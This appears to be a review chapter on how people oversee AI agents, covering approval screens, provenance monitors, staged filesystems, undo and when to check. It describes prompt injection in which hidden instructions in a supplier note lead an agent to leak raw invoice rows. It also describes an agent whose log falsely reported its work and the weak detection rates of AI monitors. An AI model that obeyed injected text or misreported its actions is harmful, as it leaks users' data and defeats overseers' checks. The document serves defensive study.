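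## Does a better approval screen lead to better decisions?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time to read each prompt would approve some harmful actions, because no single call reveals the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. A note from one supplier contains hidden instructions, which lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

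The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, a reviewer has to connect the attachment to the rows it came from and the restriction the user set at the start. An approval prompt could show that connection, but the reviewer would still have to read it and act on it.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

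Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself.

Cumulative violations can happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases, totaling $270. An approval prompt for the third purchase would look just like one for the first, as with the two `cleanup.sh` prompts.

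In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. An agent checks the total when the documents show $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but nobody checks again. Every step works as designed. Kurady and colleagues propose that software recalculate such totals from the original records before a decision becomes final.

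European payment law already requires banks to count in this way. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank normally confirms an online payment with two kinds of proof, such as a password and the customer's phone. It may skip this check for payments of up to €30, but only while the payments since the last full check total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

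Noticing that a file contains data the user wanted to keep private is harder than totaling spending. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the calls an agent actually makes and tracks where each file came from. Let *L*(*x*) be the set of sources that file *x* may contain. If the agent reads files *x* and *y* and then writes file *z*, the monitor adds everything in *L*(*x*) and *L*(*y*) to *L*(*z*). If the agent copies the raw rows into a worksheet and the worksheet into `report.csv`, the monitor still marks the report as coming from the raw rows.

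This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may read a file and use none of it. It isn't enough, since a legitimate file of totals comes from the same raw rows as a copy of them would. The monitor also has to check whether the agent added the rows up or copied them. It then compares the action with the user's restriction and classifies it as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.

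### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 people, with 20 people per screen.

- The **description screen** gave a short description of the action, like a conventional prompt.
- The **call screen** added the call's exact arguments.
- The **log screen** also quoted the user's original instructions and listed the agent's earlier steps in order.
- The **consequence screen** contained the same facts as the log screen but connected them. Just above the buttons, it stated what the action and the earlier steps would do together.

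For the invoices, the consequence statement began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." This wasn't labeled a violation, so reviewers still had to compare it with the user's restriction. They could check the statement by opening the recorded events behind it.

Each person made 12 decisions about the actions of an agent that handled email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing. Six of the actions were harmful and six were legitimate.

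| Screen | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the consequence screen approved 56% fewer harmful actions than people with the description screen (29 instead of 66), but only 6% fewer legitimate ones (103 instead of 110). If the fuller screen had only made people refuse more often at random, both numbers would have fallen by about the same proportion. So people with more information seem to have been better at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones.

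Most of the improvement came from the information itself. People with the log screen approved 27 fewer harmful actions than people with the description screen, and people with the consequence screen approved 10 fewer still. Only the second comparison tests whether how the information is arranged makes a difference, because the log and consequence screens contained the same facts.

A difference of ten approvals among 20 people is half an approval per person, which a few careless people in one group could produce. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the arrangement reduced approval of harmful actions by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their statistical model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may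 have helped a good deal or not at all. There is better evidence that it saved time, about five seconds per decision, although the interval for that estimate comes close to zero.

If the consequence screen helped because it stated the combined consequence, it should have helped most with cumulative violations, where the evidence is scattered across earlier steps. People approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the consequence screen and 29 of 80 with the log. For local violations, they approved 7 of 40 and 10 of 40. The improvement was about nine percentage points for cumulative violations and eight for local ones, so it was hardly larger for cumulative violations. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one short statement can't convey such a chain and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.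 All these groups are small.

### How far the results carry over

The gain from more information may be larger in this study than for real users. Participants were reviewing somebody else's task, and the description and call screens didn't show the user's restriction, so unless participants had learned it elsewhere, they had little to judge the action against. A real user wrote the restriction and may remember it, although perhaps not after an hour of other work.

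The harmful calls may also have looked more suspicious than the auditor example suggests. People with the call screen refused 68 of 120 harmful actions. If 40 of those 120 were local violations, as they were for the log and consequence screens, people must have refused at least 28 of the 80 cumulative ones, or 35%, compared with only 10% of the legitimate actions. Something in the calls probably revealed some of the harm, so people might do worse with a file that looks as ordinary as `report.csv`.

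The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media communities. They don't say whether they assigned people to screens at random, which would matter with such small groups. They also didn't register their analysis in advance, and describe the results as exploratory.

Half of the actions in the study were harmful, a far higher share than in normal use. Suppose people made errors at the same rates when reviewing 1,000 calls, 20 of them harmful. Someone using the consequence screen would catch about 15 of the 20, compared with nine for someone using the description screen. They would also refuse about 57 more legitimate calls and, at an extra 17 seconds per call, spend nearly five more hours reviewing. That might be reasonable for bank transfers but not for commands that list files. In practice, the rarity effect would probably change the error rates.

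More context can also make a reviewer more suspicious in general. In an experiment in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an AI model approved or blocked a coding agent's commands. When the model read the full dialogue instead of the command alone, harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but wrongful blocks of matching harmless commands rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. The people in Hossain and colleagues' study achieved a better tradeoff between preventing harm and avoiding wrongful blocks.

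They also had consequence statements that were always correct. In real use, the monitor has to work out the consequence, and it can be wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested it separately on 120 situations where the next action would break the user's restriction. It detected 107, missed seven and classified six as unknown. It raised false alarms in five of 120 harmless situations. The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it tracked where files came from, but only 48 when it didn't. It also did worse when part of the record was missing, detecting 51 of 80.

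The monitor caught 89% of violations and raised false alarms in 4% of harmless situations, while people with the consequence screen caught 76% and refused 14% of legitimate actions. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different cases, and the monitor's were scripted variants of 24 templates. Still, it suggests that when software can check a restriction, letting the software block the action may be better than asking a person to notice the violation.

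Hossain and colleagues tried this with two small open-weight models as agents. When they blocked everything the monitor classified as a violation or unknown, one agent caused harm in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and the other in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The researchers suggest sending people the unknown cases, with a clear statement of what evidence is missing.

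### When a clearer record makes people more confident

A screen can also change how sure people are of their decisions. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between someone's stated confidence and whether they turned out to be right. The score was 0.210 with the description screen and 0.143 with the consequence screen, and lower is better. But the score also improves when people are right more often, so we can't tell from it whether people who approved a harmful action were unsure about it.

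*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* examines this more directly in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two. Participants judged the agent's finished work instead of approving its actions. Like the people reading Hossain and colleagues' log screen, they had to work out from a record whether the agent had done what the user asked.

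In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and reviewed the agent's usual record, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error was that the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. This happened in six attempts, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent's log recorded that it had added three items to a restaurant order. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two of the items.

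The second study compared three shorter ways to present the record. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist. The checklist covered the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that someone buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests. The study used different tasks for each format, which may explain some of the difference.

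People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the aquarium task, a reasonable process is to open the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply the ticket prices by four visits and compare the total with the cost of passes. An agent can follow these steps whether it finds the real youth price or guesses it, and the flowchart could look the same either way. A person who finds the steps sensible has therefore learned very little about whether the answer is correct, and still needs to see where the youth price came from.

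Evidence could also mislead people. Some trusted an answer because the summary pointed to supporting screenshots, even though they hadn't looked at all of them. Leaving out the agent's process didn't solve the problem, because people then struggled to see how the facts fitted together. With the checklist, they took longest and went back to the agent's full record more often than with the other formats.

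For the final study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original design and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
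| Average confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new design, compared with 35 with the original. The detailed results imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. They did better with the new design only because they rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the original. They also found errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few participants the interval for that difference includes zero.

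The increase in confidence is also based on just 11 missed errors per design, so its size is very uncertain. The researchers suspect, plausibly, that the checklist's prominent green ticks may have made people more confident. They prepared the checklist by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded that it was met. Many participants also repeated the task themselves in a browser, which could have hidden a difference in accuracy between the designs. People might not do this in everyday use.

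The consequence statement in Hossain and colleagues' study came from the monitor's record of the agent's calls, not from the agent's own account. The agent therefore can't mislead a person by misreporting its work, though the person can still misjudge the statement.

### Showing the exact call and approving only that call

The harness should therefore generate the approval screen from the call. If the agent writes the text, the person approves a description that may be wrong even when nobody is attacking the agent, as with the restaurant order. The harness already has the call, so ordinary code can list the recipient, the attachment and anything else that affects the outcome. The agent's reason for the action can still be useful, but the screen should mark it as the agent's explanation.

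*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this with 15 AI models, and no people, as approvers. The models caught 98% of attacks with a screen generated from the call and 30% without one. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. A model reads the whole screen every time, so the experiment shows that the screen contained the necessary information, but not that a busy person would notice it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people whose call screen showed the exact arguments still approved 43% of harmful actions.

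The approval should also apply only to the action shown on the screen. Kodathala and colleagues report that in some agent products, the action that runs can differ from the one the person approved. When that can happen, even a reviewer who judges every request correctly can't reliably prevent harm.

European payment rules address this with what the European Commission calls dynamic linking. When a customer pays a plumber €40 online, their bank must tell them the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The bank can accept the code only once, so the same approval can't pay the plumber twice. The closed mandates in AP2, which cover one exact checkout, follow a similar principle.

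A harness can apply the same rule to an agent's calls:

1. It stores the exact call and generates the approval screen from it.
2. If the person approves, it records the approval together with a digital fingerprint of the call, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. Before running anything, it checks that the fingerprint still matches and that nobody has used the approval before.
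4. If anything has changed, it asks again.

A payment is simpler than many of an agent's calls because the customer cares mostly about the amount and the payee. An email can have several recipients, body text and attachments, and the approval needs to cover all of them. For an attachment such as `report.csv`, it should cover the file's contents as well as its name.

Software can tie one approval to an action too large for a person to review. When a customer approves a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to all the payees. Somebody asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) how this could work when a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. A fingerprint can cover thousands of payees as easily as one, but nobody will read them all. An agent that asks to send 1,000 emails presents the same problem.

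Payment rules also allow something like a standing rule. Customers can list trusted payees, and the bank may then skip the full check for payments to them. But customers must go through the full check to create or change the list. By contrast, Codex's "don't ask again" option creates a lasting rule with a single click.

Some evidence suggests that the payment rules work. The EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank report that payments with the full check generally had less fraud than those without it, especially card payments. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require the check. Payments to other regions may also be riskier for other reasons, and the figures don't separate the effect of dynamic linking from that of the identity checks. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the EU's planned successor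 to the current rules had not become law by early November 2026.

Criminals have responded by tricking people into approving fraudulent payments themselves. The EBA and the European Central Bank found that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, mainly because of such scams. In these cases, the code can match the amount and the payee exactly, because the customer agreed to both. Similarly, if the user in the invoice example approves `report.csv`, the agent will still send the raw rows to the auditor, even if the approval is tied to that exact file.

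## Can people review the effects instead of the commands?

In the disk-space example, even a detailed approval screen might leave out the test data, but a list of deleted files would include it. So an agent could first act in a place where its changes are easy to undo, and a person could then decide whether to keep them.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for reviewing effects, arguing that people often find it much easier to judge an outcome than the code that would produce it. It also proposes limiting the damage an agent could do, because some outcomes can't be undone. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank account.

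### Dry runs, drafts and file comparisons

In a dry run, a program lists what it would do without doing it. How complete the list is depends on how the programmer wrote the dry run. The developer could preview `cleanup.sh` only if somebody had written a preview option for it. If that option listed the old build folders without following their links, it would leave out the test data. Files can also change between the preview and the real run.

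A draft of a message or form lets the person check the recipients and the exact text before anything leaves the computer. However, an attachment such as `report.csv` looks as ordinary in a draft as in an approval prompt.

People usually review changes to files by comparing the old and new versions. *VibeJam* (2026), a platform for studying how people build websites with agents, marks each file the agent edited and highlights the lines it added or removed. Users can accept or reject the changes to one file or to the whole project. They can also preview the website with the changes in place, so someone who can't read the code may still notice a broken page.

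Most comparisons come from Git, which programmers commonly use to track versions of their code. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the large or sensitive ones. In the disk-space example, the test data had no other copy, so Git can't have been tracking it, and a Git comparison wouldn't show that the script had deleted it.

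Undo features can have similar gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's rewind feature restores files that Claude changed with its editing tools, but not files changed by shell commands. It couldn't bring back the test data either. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose undo log had the same limitation. Its developers therefore added a separate snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files.

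### How YoloFS stages an agent's work

Staging closes these gaps for files by putting a layer between the agent and the disk. YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, covers every file the agent can reach, whichever command touches it. It works like this:

1. The agent runs a command and sees what look like the normal files. If the command overwrites a file, YoloFS changes a copy. If the command deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent and leaves the original alone.
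2. If the command tries to open a file that needs permission, YoloFS pauses it and tells the user which program wants to read or write which file. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses.
3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
4. At the end, the user sees the net changes and commits them to the real files, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit its own changes or answer its own permission requests.

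Users can set rules for a file or folder, for example to allow everything, allow only reading, or ask before any change. They can add a rule while answering a request, so they don't have to predict every file the agent will need.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with the malicious package described earlier, which reads the user's login key during a routine build. The agent runs `cargo build`, a standard command for building Rust programs, without a permission prompt. When the package tries to read the key, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the prompt "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?" If the user refuses, the key stays private. The agent then sees the refused access along with the package's other changes, returns to the previous snapshot and chooses a different package.

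The user still has to answer a prompt, but this one names the file at risk. A build has no obvious need for a login key, but the user can notice that only if they know `id_rsa` is one.

In the disk-space example, the script would delete the test data only from the agent's view. The agent might notice several hundred unexpected deletions and undo them. If it didn't, the developer would see them before committing. However, the disk would stay nearly full until the commit, because the original files would still be there.

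### Eight of eleven hidden faults corrected

To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage. In one, a tool that was supposed to check code for mistakes deleted source files. Some of the damage could be foreseen by reading a short script, but three of the projects used compiled programs whose source code wasn't available.

Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks without YoloFS, but the real files were safe in all 11 with it. In eight tasks, the agent noticed the damage in the list of changes without being told to look for it, and restored the earlier snapshot. When the code checker deleted two files, for example, the agent reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool.

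In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage, and YoloFS kept it staged for the user. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be a normal part of deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings with defaults, and the agent called the result "safe and expected". In the last task, the agent assumed changes to two settings files were legitimate corrections.

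Those three changes are the ones a person would have to catch, and they also look the most reasonable. A developer may know that the old settings mattered but may still skim past a line that reads "Modified: .env". No people reviewed the changes in this test, so it measures whether the system preserves the chance to reject them, not whether anyone would.

The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code each. An unexpected deletion stands out more in a list of three changes than in a list of 3,000.

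In a second test, Zhong and colleagues gave agents 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file. They counted how often a user had to respond before the agent could continue.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with YoloFS | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Responses per task, files inside the project | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Responses per task, files outside the project | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
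| Responses per task, files reached through links | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Responses per task, overall | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of interruptions without reducing the success rate. Nearly all of the reduction came from letting the agent work inside the project without asking permission. Codex interrupted just as rarely because its sandbox also lets commands change project files freely. However, those changes go straight to the real files.

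A script answered the prompts in this test, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could. The count also leaves out the final review, because the agent can finish without it. In real use, one review might cover dozens of commands, so the total would probably still fall even with reviews counted.

Combining commands into fewer, larger reviews could also increase the share of reviews that contain harm. If one command in 1,000 does damage, about 10% of reviews covering 100 commands would include damage (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). People might look harder if one review in ten contained a problem. But the damage could still be one line among hundreds in that review, so they might overlook it because harmful lines are rare.

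### When undo restores the earlier state

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring what an agent changed. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. If an agent publishes a document, a backup can satisfy the first condition, but the third fails once an outsider has read the document.

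They use these conditions to sort tools into five classes. The counts below cover 536 tools that agents can connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back the recorded state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | 31 |
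| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table that someone can remove | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab with unsaved text | 39 |
| Irreversible | Recovery isn't possible | Sending a message to an outsider | 115 |

By this count, 57% of the tools that change anything are irreversible. The labels are unsettled drafts that Waghmare and Sufi made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Of the rest, 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class and six in a more recoverable one.

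Anthropic reports a much smaller figure for its customers' agents, with only 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls appearing to be irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, whereas Anthropic counted every use, and agents read files much more often than they email customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, and Claude labeled the calls without seeing the wider systems they ran in.

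If the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible were spread evenly, a session of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They probably cluster in work such as customer service, so many coding sessions would have none and some other sessions would have many.

The same action can also belong in different classes depending on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Plain text boxes came back intact in Chromium and Firefox but empty in Safari. Text in a richer editor, the kind many websites use for formatted writing, was lost in all three browsers.

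Undoing an agent's change can also erase work done since. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a whole file, they lost the later edits every time. A more careful method compared the file as it was before the agent's edit, just after it, and at the time of the undo. It removed only the agent's edit if the later one was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both were on the same line. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added later. Because the database then matched its starting state, a simple check would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

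Staging helps here because other people can't build on the agent's changes until someone accepts them. The real files may still change in the meantime. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that merges those changes into the agent's copy and can test the result before touching any real file. If one agent renames a function while another adds code that uses the old name, neither edit overwrites the other, but the combined program won't compile. The system would catch this and stop.

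### Secrets, messages and payments

YoloFS can discard a changed file, but it can't take a secret back from the model once an agent has read it, so it asks the user before a sensitive read instead of staging it. This only works if the user or a rule has marked the file as sensitive. In the evaluation, agents could work with anything inside the project folder without approval, and projects often contain passwords in files such as `.env`.

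YoloFS also controls only files. A malicious package can freely read the project's source code, and if it uploads that code, the upload won't appear in the review because it doesn't change any files. The review lists accesses that YoloFS blocked or asked about, but not reads that a rule allowed.

A harness can hold back a message or payment until a person approves it, but this differs from staging a file change. When a file change is staged, the agent can carry on as though it were real. For example, it can delete a folder, run the tests and see whether they still pass. An airline won't issue a booking number until it receives payment, so an agent that needs the number has to wait. The person is then approving a call before its effects exist, which has the same difficulties as any other approval prompt.

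Some of these effects allow a partial remedy. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate ordinary apps, gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. It proposes an undo screen that marks the effects the system can't reverse, because users could take a single "undo" button to mean that everything will go back to how it was. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back.

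### Too many changes to read

A list of effects can be far longer than the command that caused them. In one performance test, Zhong and colleagues used YoloFS for work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and ended up with more than 100,000 files to commit. Most were presumably source files and build output that nobody would want to inspect, but a reviewer would have to find any bad change among them.

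Grouping the files by folder would make some mistakes easy to notice, such as "412 files deleted under `testdata/`". It wouldn't help a reviewer notice the deletion of the customer's five-month-old build, which is in the same folder as the builds the developer wanted to delete. Hiding generated files would also shorten the list, but it would hide the customer's build, because builds are generated files.

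### Choices that a file comparison doesn't reveal

A short list can also leave out important effects. In one case in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Its instructions mentioned two measures of quality but didn't rank them. Codex chose the setting that raised accuracy, the share of all cases the classifier got right, from 70% to 80%. This also cut recall, the share of relevant cases the classifier found, from 100% to 33%. A file comparison would show little more than a new number in a settings file.

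When the researchers repeated the task with a review tool, Codex asked which measure had priority, and the user chose accuracy. Codex had guessed this correctly in the original run, but the user hadn't made that decision, and Codex mentioned its assumption only after delivering the result.

The researchers built AgentMonBench to test whether AI models acting as monitors can find choices like this. A choice counts as consequential if it affects the goals of the task, its constraints or the meaning of its result. It doesn't have to be a mistake. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples:

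- **Missing requirements.** The researchers deleted four or five requirements from most of the task documents. The monitor has to find places where the code settles something that the document now leaves open.
- **Silent changes.** They made five changes to each project that contradicted its documentation but still passed its existing tests. The monitor has to find all five.
- **Real sessions.** They cut off records of real coding sessions just before a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to identify the decision and point to the evidence for it.

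The real sessions are closest to what a user would need. Eight models read the records and pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. Organising each record into a graph that linked the user's demands to the agent's actions and replies raised this range to 37% to 61%. Identifying the decision was harder. On a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for a partial match, the models averaged between 0.26 and 0.51 with the plain record and barely more with the graph.

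Longer records made the evidence harder to find. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of the records to 42% for the longest third. With the graph, all three did better on the longest records, by about 11 percentage points on average.

The sessions behind these scores all contained a consequential choice. The researchers also mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that had nothing the user needed to know, and asked three models which ones to flag.

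| Monitor | Flagged when needed, plain record | Flagged when not needed, plain record | Flagged when needed, graph | Flagged when not needed, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught most of the sessions that needed attention, but only because it flagged almost every session. With the plain record, none of the three models did much better than flagging sessions at random. GLM-5.3 did clearly better with the graph, flagging 27 of the 50 sessions that needed attention and eight of the 50 that didn't. A user who read only those flagged sessions would still miss nearly half of the choices that needed attention.

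The researchers checked these three models' failures on the real sessions with the graph. Each time, the model had the relevant evidence but didn't recognise which decision mattered. A person reading a complete list of changes could fail in the same way, although they would know more about what they wanted. AgentMonBench doesn't test people, but the missed errors in finished work described earlier give little reason to expect that they would spot these choices easily.

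The real sessions may also make the task look easier than it is. The researchers found each consequential choice by starting from a user's objection, so every example involves something a user eventually noticed.

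## When should an agent stop and ask?

If a person could undo everything an agent did, they could review its work once, at the end, though this might waste a lot of time. An agent that enters the wrong hotel dates early in a task may spend the next 20 steps booking taxis and restaurants around them. Some actions, such as sending emails or payments, also can't be undone. So a person may want the agent to stop sooner, whether at every step, at intervals or only before risky actions. But each stop takes some of their attention, and people who answer many prompts seem to have little attention to spare.

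### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

The researchers behind *When Should Users Check?* watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the tasks, people checked only when the agent had finished. They usually went through the same cycle:

1. **Confirm.** They compared the final screen with what they had asked for.
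2. **Diagnose.** If something was wrong, they went through the agent's history from the beginning to find the first bad step.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** They waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. They didn't want to check everything either, and one would rather have done the task alone. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take over at any moment.

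The researchers turned this cycle into a scheduling problem, in which a program places the checks to minimise the expected total time. Its inputs are the probability that the agent gets each step right and the time it takes to confirm, inspect and redo steps. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that the first error comes at the third step after a check is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. In that case, the person would inspect three steps and correct the third, and the agent would redo everything from there to the next check. The program accounts for all such possibilities for every place the next check could go, working backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check.

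The resulting schedules put more checks where the agent is error-prone and fewer where checking is slow. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step if the agent got at most 70% of steps right. If it got 99% right, one check at the end was enough.

The researchers then tried the schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. Scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of the people preferred them.

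The time saved by scheduled checks depended on when the agent went wrong. The checks cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People spent more time confirming overall, but each check took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps, and the agent had less work to redo.

All the runs in this comparison contained an error. In a run without one, extra checks can only add time. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had no error, and agents have improved since, so the average saving in real use is probably smaller. Six of each participant's seven runs also contained an error, which gave participants good reason to look carefully.

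The experiment measured time and rework, not how much harm the checks prevented. A shopper can easily replace the wrong item in a cart but may not be able to recover a payment. The researchers leave such losses to future work and suggest studying checks that are mandatory before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is.

### How many steps between checks?

A simpler calculation, which leaves out much of the scheduling model, illustrates what the best interval depends on. Suppose a person checks every *k* steps, each check takes *c* seconds, each step takes *t* seconds, and each step has a small chance *p* of going wrong.

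The checks cost *c*/*k* per step. The chance of an error between two checks is about *pk*, and on average the agent has to redo half the interval, which takes *tk*/2. Multiplying these and dividing by the *k* steps gives *ptk*/2, so:

cost per step ≈ *c*/*k* + *ptk*/2

As the interval gets longer, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

best *k* = √(2*c*/(*pt*))

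If a check takes 20 seconds, a step takes 10 seconds and 2% of steps go wrong, the best interval between checks is √200, or about 14 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, per step | Redoing, per step | Total, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 20.1 seconds |
| 7 | 2.9 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 14 | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 28 | 0.7 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

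Checking every step is by far the worst of these choices, but the exact interval matters little. Checking twice or half as often as the ideal adds only about 25% to the overhead. A rough estimate of the error rate is therefore enough, because an estimate four times too high only halves the interval. The best interval also grows slowly as agents improve. If this agent made a tenth as many errors, the person should still check about every 45 steps.

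The rule agrees fairly well with the full model when errors are rare. For the image-editing agent that gets 99% of steps right, it also gives about 14 steps, close to a single check after step 16. It does worse when errors are common, partly because it ignores the time people spend finding an error and the chance of a second one.

If longer intervals take longer to review, *c* includes only the fixed part of the review time, such as the time it takes to switch from other work. It excludes the reading time per step because that stays the same however often the person checks. The rule also assumes that the person notices every error, which is unlikely given the studies of plans, code and finished work.

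### What a prompt is worth before an irreversible action

The interval rule treats an error as work that someone can redo. For an irreversible action, it makes more sense to compare the cost of asking with the loss that asking would prevent on average:

value of asking = chance of harm × loss × catch rate

Suppose one in 1,000 calls of a certain kind destroys eight hours of work, or 28,800 seconds. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did, each prompt saves an average of 0.001 × 28,800 × 0.136, or about 3.9 seconds of work, so asking saves time only if the review is shorter than that. With a catch rate of 80%, the limit rises to about 23 seconds.

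Participants in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per prompt when they approved every action, and those in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16 to 39 seconds, depending on the screen. At those speeds, a person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions would lose more time to the prompts than they saved. But if the agent asked about riskier actions, of which one in 100 were harmful, each prompt would save an average of 39 seconds even at that low catch rate. Choosing better which actions to ask about can therefore help more than making the reviewer much better at catching harmful ones.

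This calculation includes reading time as the only drawback of asking, but the agent may sit idle for hours if the user is away, and the user may refuse something they needed. It also leaves out the value of authorisation, since someone may want to decide whether a post goes out under their name even if the post is harmless.

Harm to other people is a more serious omission. If an agent sends a patient's records to the wrong address, the patient suffers the loss, while the user saves a few seconds by not being asked. A user who considered only their own time would have the agent ask too rarely.

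Averages also work badly for losses that no one can repair. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, has the same expected loss as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing eight hours. Most people could absorb the smaller loss, but the larger one could end a business. A company whose product performs an action with that one-in-a-million risk a million times should expect the larger loss to happen to somebody. Other losses, such as the only photographs of a dead relative, can't sensibly be measured in hours.

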